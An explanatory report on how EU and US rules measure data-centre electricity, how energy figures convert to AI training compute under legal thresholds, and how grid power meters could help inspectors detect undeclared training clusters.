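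The 2026 round was the first without these allowances, and coverage was still poor. About 770 facilities had to report, but only half did, according to an anonymous Commission official cited in Mereu's *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026). The database may still cover most of the sector's electricity consumption if the missing facilities are mostly small server rooms, but it may cover much less than half if they include several large campuses. Doubling the reported total to estimate the sector's consumption assumes that the missing facilities are of average size.

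Lenoir and colleagues point out that the directive excludes data centres used for defence, that data centres built with EU funding can be exempt whatever their size, and that the directive does not cover planned ones.

### The European label

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which would use the database to give data centres with more than 500 kW of IT capacity public ratings from A to G. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine it, and the Commission expects the first labels in 2027 and a review by the end of 2028, according to *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The two months should have ended in late November, though the Parliament or the Council can ask for more time.

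The label would be the first official public information about individual European data centres. *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Jones, 2026) describes a version in which the database issues labels automatically and the energy class depends on PUE. Half of the facilities didn't report in 2026, so the database would presumably have no data for their labels.

The European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (March 2026) requires a PUE of 1.15 or lower for class A and up to 1.25 for class B. With these limits, a site's class can depend on where the IT meter is. Suppose a site draws 23.2 MW, loses 0.4 MW between the UPS and the racks, and delivers 20 MW to the servers. A meter at the racks gives a PUE of 1.16, which is class B. A meter at the UPS, where the 2024 regulation puts it, gives 1.14, which is class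 A. All of class A falls in the range where ISO/IEC advise metering closer to the servers. The final regulation may have changed the bands or the metering.

Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the draft for not addressing the efficiency of IT infrastructure. Because the class depends only on PUE, a building full of idle servers could be rated A, as could a campus that uses a hundred times as much electricity as a C-rated site.

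Technology industry groups have a different complaint, which is that uniform criteria ignore differences in climate and water stress. The Computer and Communications Industry Association published its objection, Peters's *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026), on the day the Commission announced the scheme. The groups' argument is a good one against using the label to judge an operator's skill, since a well-run site in Seville will probably need more cooling than a mediocre one in Sweden. It is a weaker argument against a customer using the label to choose where to place servers, because the Seville site would still use the extra electricity.

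Mereu, following the news site EUobserver, reports another weakness: the scheme would accept annual certificates for renewable electricity, without hourly matching.

The label sets no limit on energy use, as Nordqvist (2026) explains in *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards*. The Commission is consulting on compulsory standards until 14 December 2026 and plans a legislative proposal for the second quarter of 2027. The ideas under discussion include a PUE below 1.5 for existing data centres by 2030. New ones would need a design PUE below 1.3 and a PUE below 1.4 within three years of opening.

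### The American survey

The EIA's proposed form, EIA-872, would cover every American data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. "Design capacity" presumably means the load a building can support, so the half-empty European hall in the earlier example would have to respond if it were in the United States. The agency plans to run the survey in 2027, collect data for 2026, and publish national statistics on energy use and electricity demand.

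The notice estimates 12,200 hours of work for 1,400 responses, or just under nine hours each. That may be enough time for an operator to compile annual totals from its meters and bills, but it would not be nearly enough to divide those totals among AI models.

Voltgrid News notes that the notice doesn't specify whether answering would be compulsory. This matters because only half of the facilities responded even to Europe's compulsory scheme in 2026. The EIA's three pilot studies this year, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, were voluntary. EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had asked for a mandatory annual survey, that the type of approval used for the pilots requires them to be voluntary. The agency said it had identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data centre, with questions on energy sources, electricity consumption,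 servers and cooling.

A new federal survey also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which takes months (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The EIA tried a faster route in February 2024, when it began surveying cryptocurrency miners under an emergency authorisation. Utility Dive reports that an industry group sued, partly because it said some questions targeted proprietary data, and that the agency withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the data it had collected. The slower procedure should make the new survey harder to challenge on the same grounds.

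### The bills in Congress

The Beyer-Barragán bill is the only one of the four schemes aimed specifically at AI. It covers sites that house equipment for training, fine-tuning or running AI models, but sets no minimum share for that equipment. A 60 MW campus with a few racks of accelerators might therefore have to report on all its operations, and readers could mistake the result for a total for AI alone.

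Under the bill, the EPA would write detailed reporting rules after consulting other agencies and the public. The rules would cover grid power, on-site generation, backup power, PUE and "carbon intensity per task", among other things. If an operator sent no report within six months of the deadline, the EPA could fine it based on the size of its facilities and the length of the delay. A 2024 version of the bill would have made reporting voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

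Vindman's bill has stiffer penalties, of up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports. It also covers proposed data centres, which the European database leaves out. Representative Debbie Dingell's Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act, introduced in the first week of December, would likewise require developers to disclose projected demand before they receive a permit (Edwards, 2026, *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills*). A public register would need to keep permit forecasts separate from metered annual use.

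None of these bills has become law, and all will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in the new House, where Democrats will have a majority. Representative Suhas Subramanyam's H.R. 9372, a more technical bill, has got further. It would standardise how the federal government studies the energy and water use of data centres, and the House science committee approved it 34 to 1 in June (Davidson, 2026, *House committee advances data center study bill*).

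### Is this campus above 50 MW?

The table describes a hypothetical campus with IT equipment rated at 40 MW in total and a PUE of 1.3. Its servers are assumed to draw power like the H100 servers described earlier, which averaged up to 76% of their rating in heavy training and briefly reached 86%. The 60 MW grid connection is an invented figure that leaves the owner some room to expand.

| Measure of size | Calculation | Result | Above 50 MW? |
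|---|---|---|---|
| Rated IT load | | 40 MW | No |
| Rated facility power | 40 × 1.3 | 52 MW | Yes |
| Grid connection | | 60 MW | Yes |
| Average draw | 40 × 0.76 × 1.3 | 40 MW | No |
| Measured peak | 40 × 0.86 × 1.3 | 45 MW | No |

The campus is the same in every row. It is far above the European and EIA thresholds by any of these measures, so the choice of measure matters only for the 50 MW threshold.

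The Beyer-Barragán bill covers a site if either its "maximum rated power capacity" or its "total peak power load" exceeds 50 MW. This campus has a peak load of 45 MW, so whether the bill covers it depends on its rated capacity. "Maximum rated power capacity" could mean the rating of the IT equipment (40 MW), of the whole facility (52 MW) or of the electrical connection (60 MW). The bill doesn't define the phrase, so the EPA or a court would have to decide.

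Two other bills in the U.S. Congress would classify the campus differently. One would require annual reports to the state for each data centre with a peak demand of at least 25 MW, which would include the campus. The other, on who pays for data centres' electricity, uses a threshold of aggregate peak demand above 50 MW, which would exclude it.

Rated facility power seems a better threshold than measured peak for deciding who must report, even though it would include some campuses that never draw 50 MW. It changes only when the equipment does, and an official can check it against equipment lists before a site has run for a year. Measured peak is the right quantity for a grid planner, but it depends on the weather. If the PUE rose to 1.46 on the hottest afternoon while the servers were at their peak, the campus would draw just over 50 MW. An operator near the threshold could also limit its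 chips' power, as Meta did, and no longer have to report.

A threshold based on the grid connection has a worse flaw. If the owner installed 30 MW of gas turbines and asked the utility for only 30 MW, the campus would not have to report.

Owners can also divide a site, but the Senate text counts "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" together. Two neighbouring 30 MW buildings would therefore be covered if the same rule applied to both. Two buildings 20 kilometres apart that train one model over a fibre link are harder to classify, because the bill doesn't say what kind of connection counts.

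### Confidential or public?

The European regulation treats every indicator for an individual data centre as commercially confidential. The Commission can see all the reports, and each national government can see those from its own territory. By contrast, the directive behind the regulation requires member states to make operators publish this information unless trade-secret or confidentiality law protects it.

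Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes how journalists filed freedom of information requests for the full set of indicators in all 27 member states and asked the Commission for a sample. After a year of what they call stonewalling by the Commission, they made a legal filing to the compliance committee of the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. Lenoir and colleagues also say that, to their knowledge, requests from civil society have failed.

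Operators have commercial reasons to keep a site's figures confidential. A competitor who knew a site's installed IT power and its IT energy could work out how full and how busy the site was. Tenants could use the same figures when negotiating rent. If one AI company occupies the whole building, a rise in consumption could reveal that it has started a large training run. Confidentiality could also improve the data, because companies may answer a survey more fully if the agency promises to publish only aggregates.

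But national totals are of little use to people living near a particular site, or to a researcher who wants to know whether large AI campuses are more efficient than older buildings. Outsiders have to rely on estimates, such as those Schmidt and Joyner (2026) published in *Revealed* on 3 December for the energy use, water use and emissions of thousands of European projects. Such estimates usually have to start from planned capacity, which has the same problem as the 50 MW example.

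The case for secrecy is much stronger for tenants' data and monthly readings than for a site's total electricity use in the previous year. A single annual figure reveals little about when a training run began, and Google already publishes quarterly PUE for each campus. The Senate bill handles this better than the European regulation because it would make public everything except information that qualifies for the confidential-business exemption in US freedom of information law, so an operator would need a reason to withhold a particular number.

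### From a building to a model

Even if every reported figure were published, readers could not work out how much energy a given model used. Suppose the 40 MW campus runs at its average draw for a year. Its report would show about 346 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in total, of which 266 GWh went to IT equipment. Internal records (invented for this example) show that 66 GWh of the IT energy went to storage, networks and ordinary computing. The AI servers used 110 GWh to train model A, 60 GWh to answer questions with model B, and 30 GWh while idle.

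The table multiplies each model's share by the PUE of 1.3.

| Treatment of idle energy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 143 GWh | 78 GWh |
| Share it in proportion to active energy | 168 GWh | 92 GWh |
| Assign it all to the chatbot service | 143 GWh | 117 GWh |

Model B's figure is 50% higher in the last row than in the first, though the campus total is the same. The last row makes the most sense if the idle machines were kept ready for users, and the second row does if they were spare capacity for both jobs. The models also account for some of the storage and network energy, and dividing it would require another rule.

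To connect facility reports to models, a regulator would therefore need:

- a log of which model each server was working for, hour by hour
- energy readings for those servers, or estimates calibrated against a meter
- one rule for dividing the energy of idle and shared equipment
- a list of every site that trained or ran the model, with dates.

Google already keeps the first two kinds of record for Gemini. In a rented building, the landlord and the tenant would each hold part of these records. The European regulation lets landlords collect their tenants' figures through an anonymous internal system. This protects the tenants, but it removes the names a regulator would need to match a building with a developer.

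Facility reports follow the calendar year, so a training run from October to February would be split between two reports. The European database also has no entry for a site in Texas, even if a developer trained a model there that Europeans use. Lenoir and colleagues make a similar point about digital services in general, noting that 53% of French digital usage originates outside France.

The American bill's "carbon intensity per task" would come closest to connecting a building's energy use with the work done there. But a landlord doesn't know how many tasks its tenants' servers completed, and the bill doesn't define a task or the method for calculating emissions. A data centre that mostly handled short chat answers would report far less carbon per task than one running coding agents, even if both used identical servers equally efficiently.

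In Europe, the model documentation required by the AI Act could eventually connect developers' energy claims to individual data centres. According to Jones, the data that the Commission's study lists as necessary include the location of the computation and the data centre's overhead. If developers had to name each facility and report the energy they used there, officials could add up the claims for a site and compare the sum with the site's metered total. A sum above the total would show that somebody had made a mistake or counted the same energy twice. A sum below it would be harder to interpret, because the difference could be ordinary computing, idle machines or an undeclared model.

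## Turning energy into compute, and compute into energy

The EU and American thresholds are set in arithmetic operations, but a data centre's meter records kilowatt-hours, so an official who wants to compare the two has to convert one into the other. The calculation is short, but it needs several numbers that only the developer knows, and it works only if both figures cover the same equipment and the same runs.

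### The conversion

For a training run,

compute = chip-seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

energy = chip-hours × power per chip × PUE.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Dividing the top formula by the bottom one removes the number of chips and the length of the run:

FLOP per kilowatt-hour = 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation / (kilowatts per chip × PUE).

An official with an energy figure therefore needs to know what kind of chip the developer used, how well the developer used it, and how much other equipment the figure includes, but not how many chips ran or for how long.

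Take a run of exactly 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, under these assumptions:

- Every chip is an NVIDIA H100, with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers.
- Utilisation averages 40% over all the chip-hours counted, including time lost to restarts.
- Power per chip stays constant.
- The chip-hours cover only the run itself, without experiments or idle machines.
- Storage and the network between servers use no electricity.

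The run then takes 10^25 / (989 × 10^12 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 7.0 million chip-hours. Ten thousand H100s would finish in 29 days. The table gives the energy for several combinations of power figure and PUE, using the watts per H100 from *From the chip to the server*. The last column reverses the calculation for a developer that reports 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

| Power figure | Watts per H100 | PUE | Energy for 10^25 FLOP | Compute implied by 10 GWh |
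|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rating | 700 | left out | 4.9 GWh | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Measured server draw | 970 | left out | 6.8 GWh | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Measured server draw | 970 | 1.15 | 7.8 GWh | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Server rating | 1,275 | 1.5 | 13.4 GWh | 0.75 × 10^25 |

The model's compute is twice the European threshold if the 10 GWh covers only the chips, but a quarter below it if the developer got that figure by multiplying server ratings by a PUE of 1.5.

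Only part of this 2.7-fold range comes from the boundary. Adding the host multiplies the energy by 1.39, and adding the building multiplies it by 1.5. The remaining factor of 1.31 is an estimation error, the gap between a server's rated power and its actual draw. A developer could remove that error by metering its servers, but its figure would still depend on whether it included the building.

### Utilisation, number format and chip generation

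The other inputs can change the result as much as the boundary does. This table varies them one at a time. Every row uses the chip's rated power and leaves out the host and the building, so the boundary stays fixed. The peak speeds come from NVIDIA's specifications.

| Case | Energy for 10^25 FLOP | Compute implied by 10 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 4.9 GWh | 2.0 × 10^25 |
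| Utilisation of 20% | 9.8 GWh | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Utilisation of 60% | 3.3 GWh | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit numbers | 2.5 GWh | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| A100 chips | 8.9 GWh | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| GB200 chips | 3.3 GWh | 3.0 × 10^25 |

The utilisation range of 20 to 60% comes from *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). This is an external study for the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), which released it in October of that year. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data to arrive from memory or for other calculations to finish.

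The table somewhat overstates the effect of utilisation, because a chip that spends more time waiting usually draws less power, though not proportionally less. In the nine H100 training runs that Newkirk and colleagues analysed, the average draw per server varied by a factor of 1.7. Even if the servers with the lowest utilisation always drew the least power, a fall in utilisation from 60% to 20% would raise the energy by a factor of about 1.8.

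The assumed 40% utilisation can be checked against the training run of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Erben and colleagues use the model's design to calculate its training compute, getting 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed one. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours. Together, these figures imply a utilisation of 35 to 37%, so an outsider's assumption of 40% would have been 8 to 16% too high.

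Number format matters because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, at the same rated power. Vladimir Nesov gives a ratio of 4.4 for NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips in a comment on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). If that is right, number format could soon become the largest uncertainty in the table.

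Analysts can easily pair a utilisation with the wrong peak. DeepSeek-V3 used about 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed as the H100, so utilisation was 33% of the 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and utilisation was only 17% of the 8-bit peak. An analyst who knew about the 8-bit training and applied the usual 40% to the 8-bit peak would have overestimated the compute 2.4-fold, while one who didn't know and used the 16-bit peak would have been only about 20% too high.

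Utilisation matters most of the three for now. The chip generation has a similar effect (2.7-fold from the A100 to the GB200), but outsiders can often find out which chips a company used. A developer can state the number format in a word, but utilisation has to come from the developer's logs, and it differs between stages of the same project.

Converting energy to compute at a standard 40% is least reliable for reinforcement learning. In the final post-training specific to Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, generating attempts at problems took 87% of the energy. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so if the developers trained once on every attempt, generation would account for only about a quarter of the operations in reinforcement learning. Generation performed far fewer operations per kilowatt-hour than pre-training does, so converting its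 energy at 40% would greatly overestimate the compute.

The conversion is still good enough for some purposes. For one run on H100s, the most extreme combinations of the assumptions above put the energy for 10^25 FLOP anywhere between 1.6 and 27 GWh. A run that used 1 GWh would be below the European threshold under all of them, and one that used 100 GWh would be above it. The 10 GWh run falls in the middle, where an official would need the developer's own records. (For the American threshold of 10^26, all these energies are ten times larger.)

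### What the EU counts as training compute

In an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission explained how it will count operations. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

A developer can choose between two main methods. The hardware-based estimate is the compute formula above: number of chips, times seconds, times peak speed, times utilisation. The architecture-based estimate starts from the model's design. For a large language model that uses all its parameters for every token, it is roughly

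compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each training token, each parameter takes about 2 operations when the model makes a prediction and 4 when the computer works backwards to adjust it. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues add that only the active parameters count in models that activate some of their parameters at a time.

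All operations count equally toward the threshold, whatever the number format, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could reach it with half the electricity. Erben and colleagues defend equal counting by arguing that models trained with the same number of operations have nearly the same capabilities, even when their number formats differ.

The estimate has to be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A reported 0.8 × 10^25 could therefore mean a true value as high as 1.04 × 10^25. For any reported figure between 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^25, the model could be on either side of the threshold.

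The choice of method can matter just as much. Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A model could come out at 0.8 × 10^25 by one method and 1.1 × 10^25 by the other. They recommend that regulators use the geometric mean, here 0.94 × 10^25, and that developers report both estimates, although the Commission requires only one.

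For the 10^25 threshold, the general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including computation used to generate synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computation for all 100. It may leave out the computation behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because nobody can reliably tell that data apart from other public data.

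Under this exception, two developers that did identical work may have to count different amounts of compute. Ai2 used about 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate and filter data for Olmo 3, more than three times as many as it used for the final training runs. If the resulting data are public, as Ai2's generally are, that compute need not count. A company that kept the same data private would have to count it. A developer slightly above the threshold could get below it by publishing its data.

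Erben and colleagues would have left out reusable synthetic data. They compare it to text written by people, which can train any number of models, and doubt that an auditor could work out which model produced it. They acknowledge, though, that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. They would include data that are useful only to the model in training, as with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it about 10^11, so an estimate based only on the learning step would miss more than 99% of the computation.

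The guidelines also include a narrower count for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, for which the indicative threshold is 10^23 FLOP. Here the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The same model can therefore have two correct compute figures under the same law.

### The compute boundary against the energy boundary

Electricity meters measure the energy a cluster uses for all its operations, including any that the law does not count. The table assumes that the developer does all the work at one site.

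| Activity | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? | Uses metered electricity? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that become public | No | Yes |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | Yes |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No | Yes |
| Training a teacher model or a reward model | No | Yes |
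| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | Yes |
| Host, cooling and idle machines | No | Yes |

In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Recomputation is a common way to fit a large model into limited memory, in which the software discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. Full recomputation adds about 2 operations per parameter and token to the usual 6, so the chips perform a third more operations than count under the law.

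The guidelines do not list abandoned training runs. Under the general rule, such runs seem to fall outside the count unless their parameters end up in the final model, and Erben and colleagues recommend ignoring them.

The invented company from *What AI developers must report about their models* shows how these exclusions affect a check. It used 5 million H100-hours for its final run and 10 million for experiments and failed runs. At 40% utilisation, the final run took 0.71 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The company could report 3,500 megawatt-hours (MWh) if it counted only the final run's chips at their rated power, or about 17,000 MWh if it counted all the runs and included the servers and building.

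Suppose the company reports 17,000 MWh. An official who divides by the correct server draw and PUE gets 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The company then appears to have hidden a model at twice the threshold, although it declared everything the law requires. The official handled the hardware boundary correctly, and the whole error comes from the experiments included in the energy figure. If the company instead reports 3,500 MWh and the official treats that as the figure for the whole building, the result is 0.45 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too low.

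A developer's meter can also miss some computation that counts in law. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of its pre-training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. GPT-4o, a stronger model, produced the data, so the meter on phi-4's training cluster would show only the training. A start-up that bought such data through another company's online service could not easily estimate the operations either, because it would not know the model's size or the hardware.

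### Should the teacher count?

Epoch AI objects that rules that count only a model's own training miss much of the computation behind its abilities. One of its examples is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Under the Commission's exclusions, a model trained with 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP stays below the threshold even if training its teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Reward models raise the same problem because building one can involve generating and scoring millions of answers.

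The case for leaving out a teacher model's compute is that nobody knows how to divide it among the student models. If a teacher has ten students and each counts the teacher's compute in full, the same operations are counted ten times. Erben and colleagues also point out that there is no reliable way to convert an improvement that came from another model into a number of operations.

Leaving out the teacher's compute to avoid double counting is defensible bookkeeping, but it does not make the student less capable. The exclusion matters most when a company does not release the teacher. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research or development before they reach the market, so the project's largest computation might never be checked against the threshold. The Commission can still classify the student as having systemic risk on other grounds. Knowing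 the teacher's compute would help it do so, and reporting that figure separately would avoid the double counting.

### An estimate cannot check its own source

Under the AI Act and its Code of Practice, developers may estimate training energy from the computing resources they used. These estimates give a reasonable rough idea of how much electricity AI training consumes, but they are useless for checking the compute figure.

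Suppose a developer trains a model on H100s with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the servers use 13.6 GWh, but the developer declares only 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP. It calculates the energy entry from the declared compute, assuming 40% utilisation and 970 watts per chip, and reports 6.1 GWh. An official who applies the same assumptions in reverse gets 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The result matches the declaration, but it would have done so whatever number the developer had declared, because the energy figure was calculated from that number.

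Comparing the compute and energy figures also reveals nothing if the developer calculated both from one list of chip-hours. A list that omits half the chips will halve both figures, so they will still agree. An exact match may even be a warning sign, since real utilisation and power draw rarely equal the textbook values.

Comparing the architecture-based estimate with the chip-hours is a better test, because the two start from different records. If a developer declares 10^25 FLOP from its parameters and tokens but lists 14 million H100-hours, the implied utilisation is 20%, which is at the bottom of the normal range, and the official could ask what else the chips were doing. Erben and colleagues recommend asking for both estimates partly for this reason. All the records still come from the developer, though, and one willing to falsify its token count could make the chip-hours match. The official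 could catch this only with a reading that doesn't depend on the developer's account, such as one from a meter (*Power meters as a check on declared computing* takes up how well this could work).

### The legal threshold and outsiders' estimates

Changing the energy boundary never moves a model across a legal threshold, because the number of operations stays the same. A developer that adds cooling to its energy figure has the same duties as before under the AI Act or the American state laws. The boundary matters when someone has to infer the number of operations from electricity use, as journalists, researchers and rival companies often do.

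Suppose an analyst learns that a company ran a 100 MW data centre full of H100s at full power for 90 days before releasing a model. Assuming a server draw of 970 watts per GPU, a PUE of 1.15 and 40% utilisation, the 216 GWh consumed converts to 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the American threshold. If only a fifth of the electricity went to the final training run and the rest to experiments and customers, the run used 0.55 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

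In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) states that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the totals include post-training, according to backslashN.

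In March 2025 the company had already corrected the writer Ethan Mollick, telling him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). That cost is consistent with training compute below 10^26 FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour, $30 million would pay for 15 million H100-hours, or about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

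Outside estimates of training compute can go wrong, as Nesov found when he revised his guess for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, in his reply to the December announcement. He had guessed that it was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers, using the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. He now guesses 16-bit numbers and about 25,000 H100s. Half the chips at half the speed would do a quarter of the operations in the same time. He also reduced his estimates of the active parameters from 650 to 450 billion and of the training tokens per parameter from 120 to 60, and the architecture formula then gives 0.73 × 10^26 operations, also about a quarter of the original. The estimated electricity would fall only by half, because the number format doesn't affect the chips' rated power. If the run did use 16-bit numbers, somebody who knew its true energy use but assumed 8-bit training would still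 overestimate the compute twofold.

These remain guesses, and Nesov notes that Anthropic did not specify what kind of FLOP it was counting. Anthropic's totals also may or may not include synthetic data generation, which European law counts and Epoch AI leaves out of its estimates of training compute. An outside estimate and a company's figure could differ for that reason alone.

The size of such errors will matter more if legislators adopt a lower threshold. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, a tenth of the current American one, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects this threshold to cover more Claude models. However, a model that outsiders estimate at 3 × 10^26 FLOP but that actually used 0.7 × 10^26 is misclassified under the current American threshold, while both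 figures are above the proposed one.

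## Power meters as a check on declared computing

An energy figure that a developer calculates from its own records can't reveal that those records are false. Proposals for AI agreements therefore call for readings from meters that somebody else controls.

Electricity is a useful check on declared computing because utilities and data centres already meter it, chips can't compute without it, and an inspector can read a meter without access to the developer's code or data. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware and rated power monitoring as usable today for coarse detection. The largest sites are also hard to conceal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses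 as much power as a small city and needs transmission lines that satellites can photograph. They also expect governments to share electricity data more readily than most other intelligence.

Ansari's main reservation is that climate simulations and other heavy computing also draw a lot of power. As of April 2026, no published study had measured how often a power-based test would mistake such work for AI training.

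Two papers from the autumn of 2026 quantify what power meters can do. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asks whether a government could use the electricity grid to find undeclared chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, ask whether a meter at a declared data centre could show that the operator is training a model while claiming only to answer users. An inspector would need both checks, because an honest account of the declared sites would not reveal a secret one.

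### From 16 chips to a building's meter

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. An unregistered cluster could have a combined peak speed of at most 16 H100-equivalents and no more memory than 16 H100s. Larger clusters would have to be in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years at peak speed to reach 10^24 FLOP.

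This limit is a quantity of computing hardware, but a utility's meter records kilowatts (kW). Parshall converts one into the other for a cluster of 16 H100s:

- The chips are rated at 700 watts each, or 11.2 kW in total.
- The servers draw about 1 kW per chip in heavy use, or 16 kW.
- Cooling adds 60%, which brings the load at the building's meter to about 26 kW.

That is roughly as much as 20 average American households use. The middle step agrees well with the 970 watts per chip measured in heavy training, but the cooling overhead is much less certain, and Parshall gives a range of 30 to 110%. Even 30% is about twice the overhead of a modern AI data centre, which seems reasonable for servers in an ordinary building with ordinary air conditioning.

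| Cooling overhead | Load of 16 H100s at the meter | H100s that would explain a 26 kW load |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 kW | 20 |
| 60% | 26 kW | 16 |
| 110% | 34 kW | 12 |

A 26 kW load could therefore come from 12 chips, which the agreement would allow without registration, or from 20, which would have to be registered. An inspector who divided the load by 700 watts per chip, forgetting the servers and cooling, would expect to find 37. An inspector who checked only loads above 25 kW would miss 16 chips in a building with efficient cooling. Lowering the cut-off to 20 kW would catch them, but more ordinary businesses would exceed it.

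The right cut-off also depends on the chip. Parshall estimates that one server with eight B200s computes about as fast as 18 H100s and would draw about 18 kW at the meter. A power reading can justify an inspection, but the inspector still has to count the chips.

### How many buildings to visit

A cluster with its own meter would be fairly easy to find, according to Parshall. It would stand out among homes. Among businesses, only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW, and most of those use much less electricity at night. Parshall measures this with the load factor, a building's average load divided by its peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster that trains day and night would be close to 1.

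In a sample of 796 metered buildings, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,000 to check. But the sample is not representative, and it covers only buildings that average at least 50 kW, about twice the load of the cluster. A national model of commercial buildings gives a far lower share.

Finding a cluster that shares a meter with a larger business is harder. Parshall assumes that the cluster would be noticeable unless the site's average load was at least five times its own, which leaves about 235,000 candidate sites. The meter can't narrow these down further, so inspectors would choose sites at random. The number of visits they need is

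visits = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / d,

where N is the number of candidate sites, S is the number of hidden clusters taking part in one training run, g is the desired chance of finding at least one of them, and d is the chance that a visit to the right site succeeds.

Parshall considers training runs that take two years and are split among many small clusters, which exchange their results over the internet. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 131 clusters of 16 H100s. By the formula, a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster requires about 5,300 visits over the two years, assuming that a visit to a cluster's site always finds it. The table shows the annual figures for three sizes of run.

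| Training run | Clusters needed | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more sites, and finding any one site exposes the run. The method is much less suited to enforcing the draft agreement's own limit, because under Parshall's assumptions about chip speed, a run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would need only two clusters. The formula then gives about 91,000 inspections a year.

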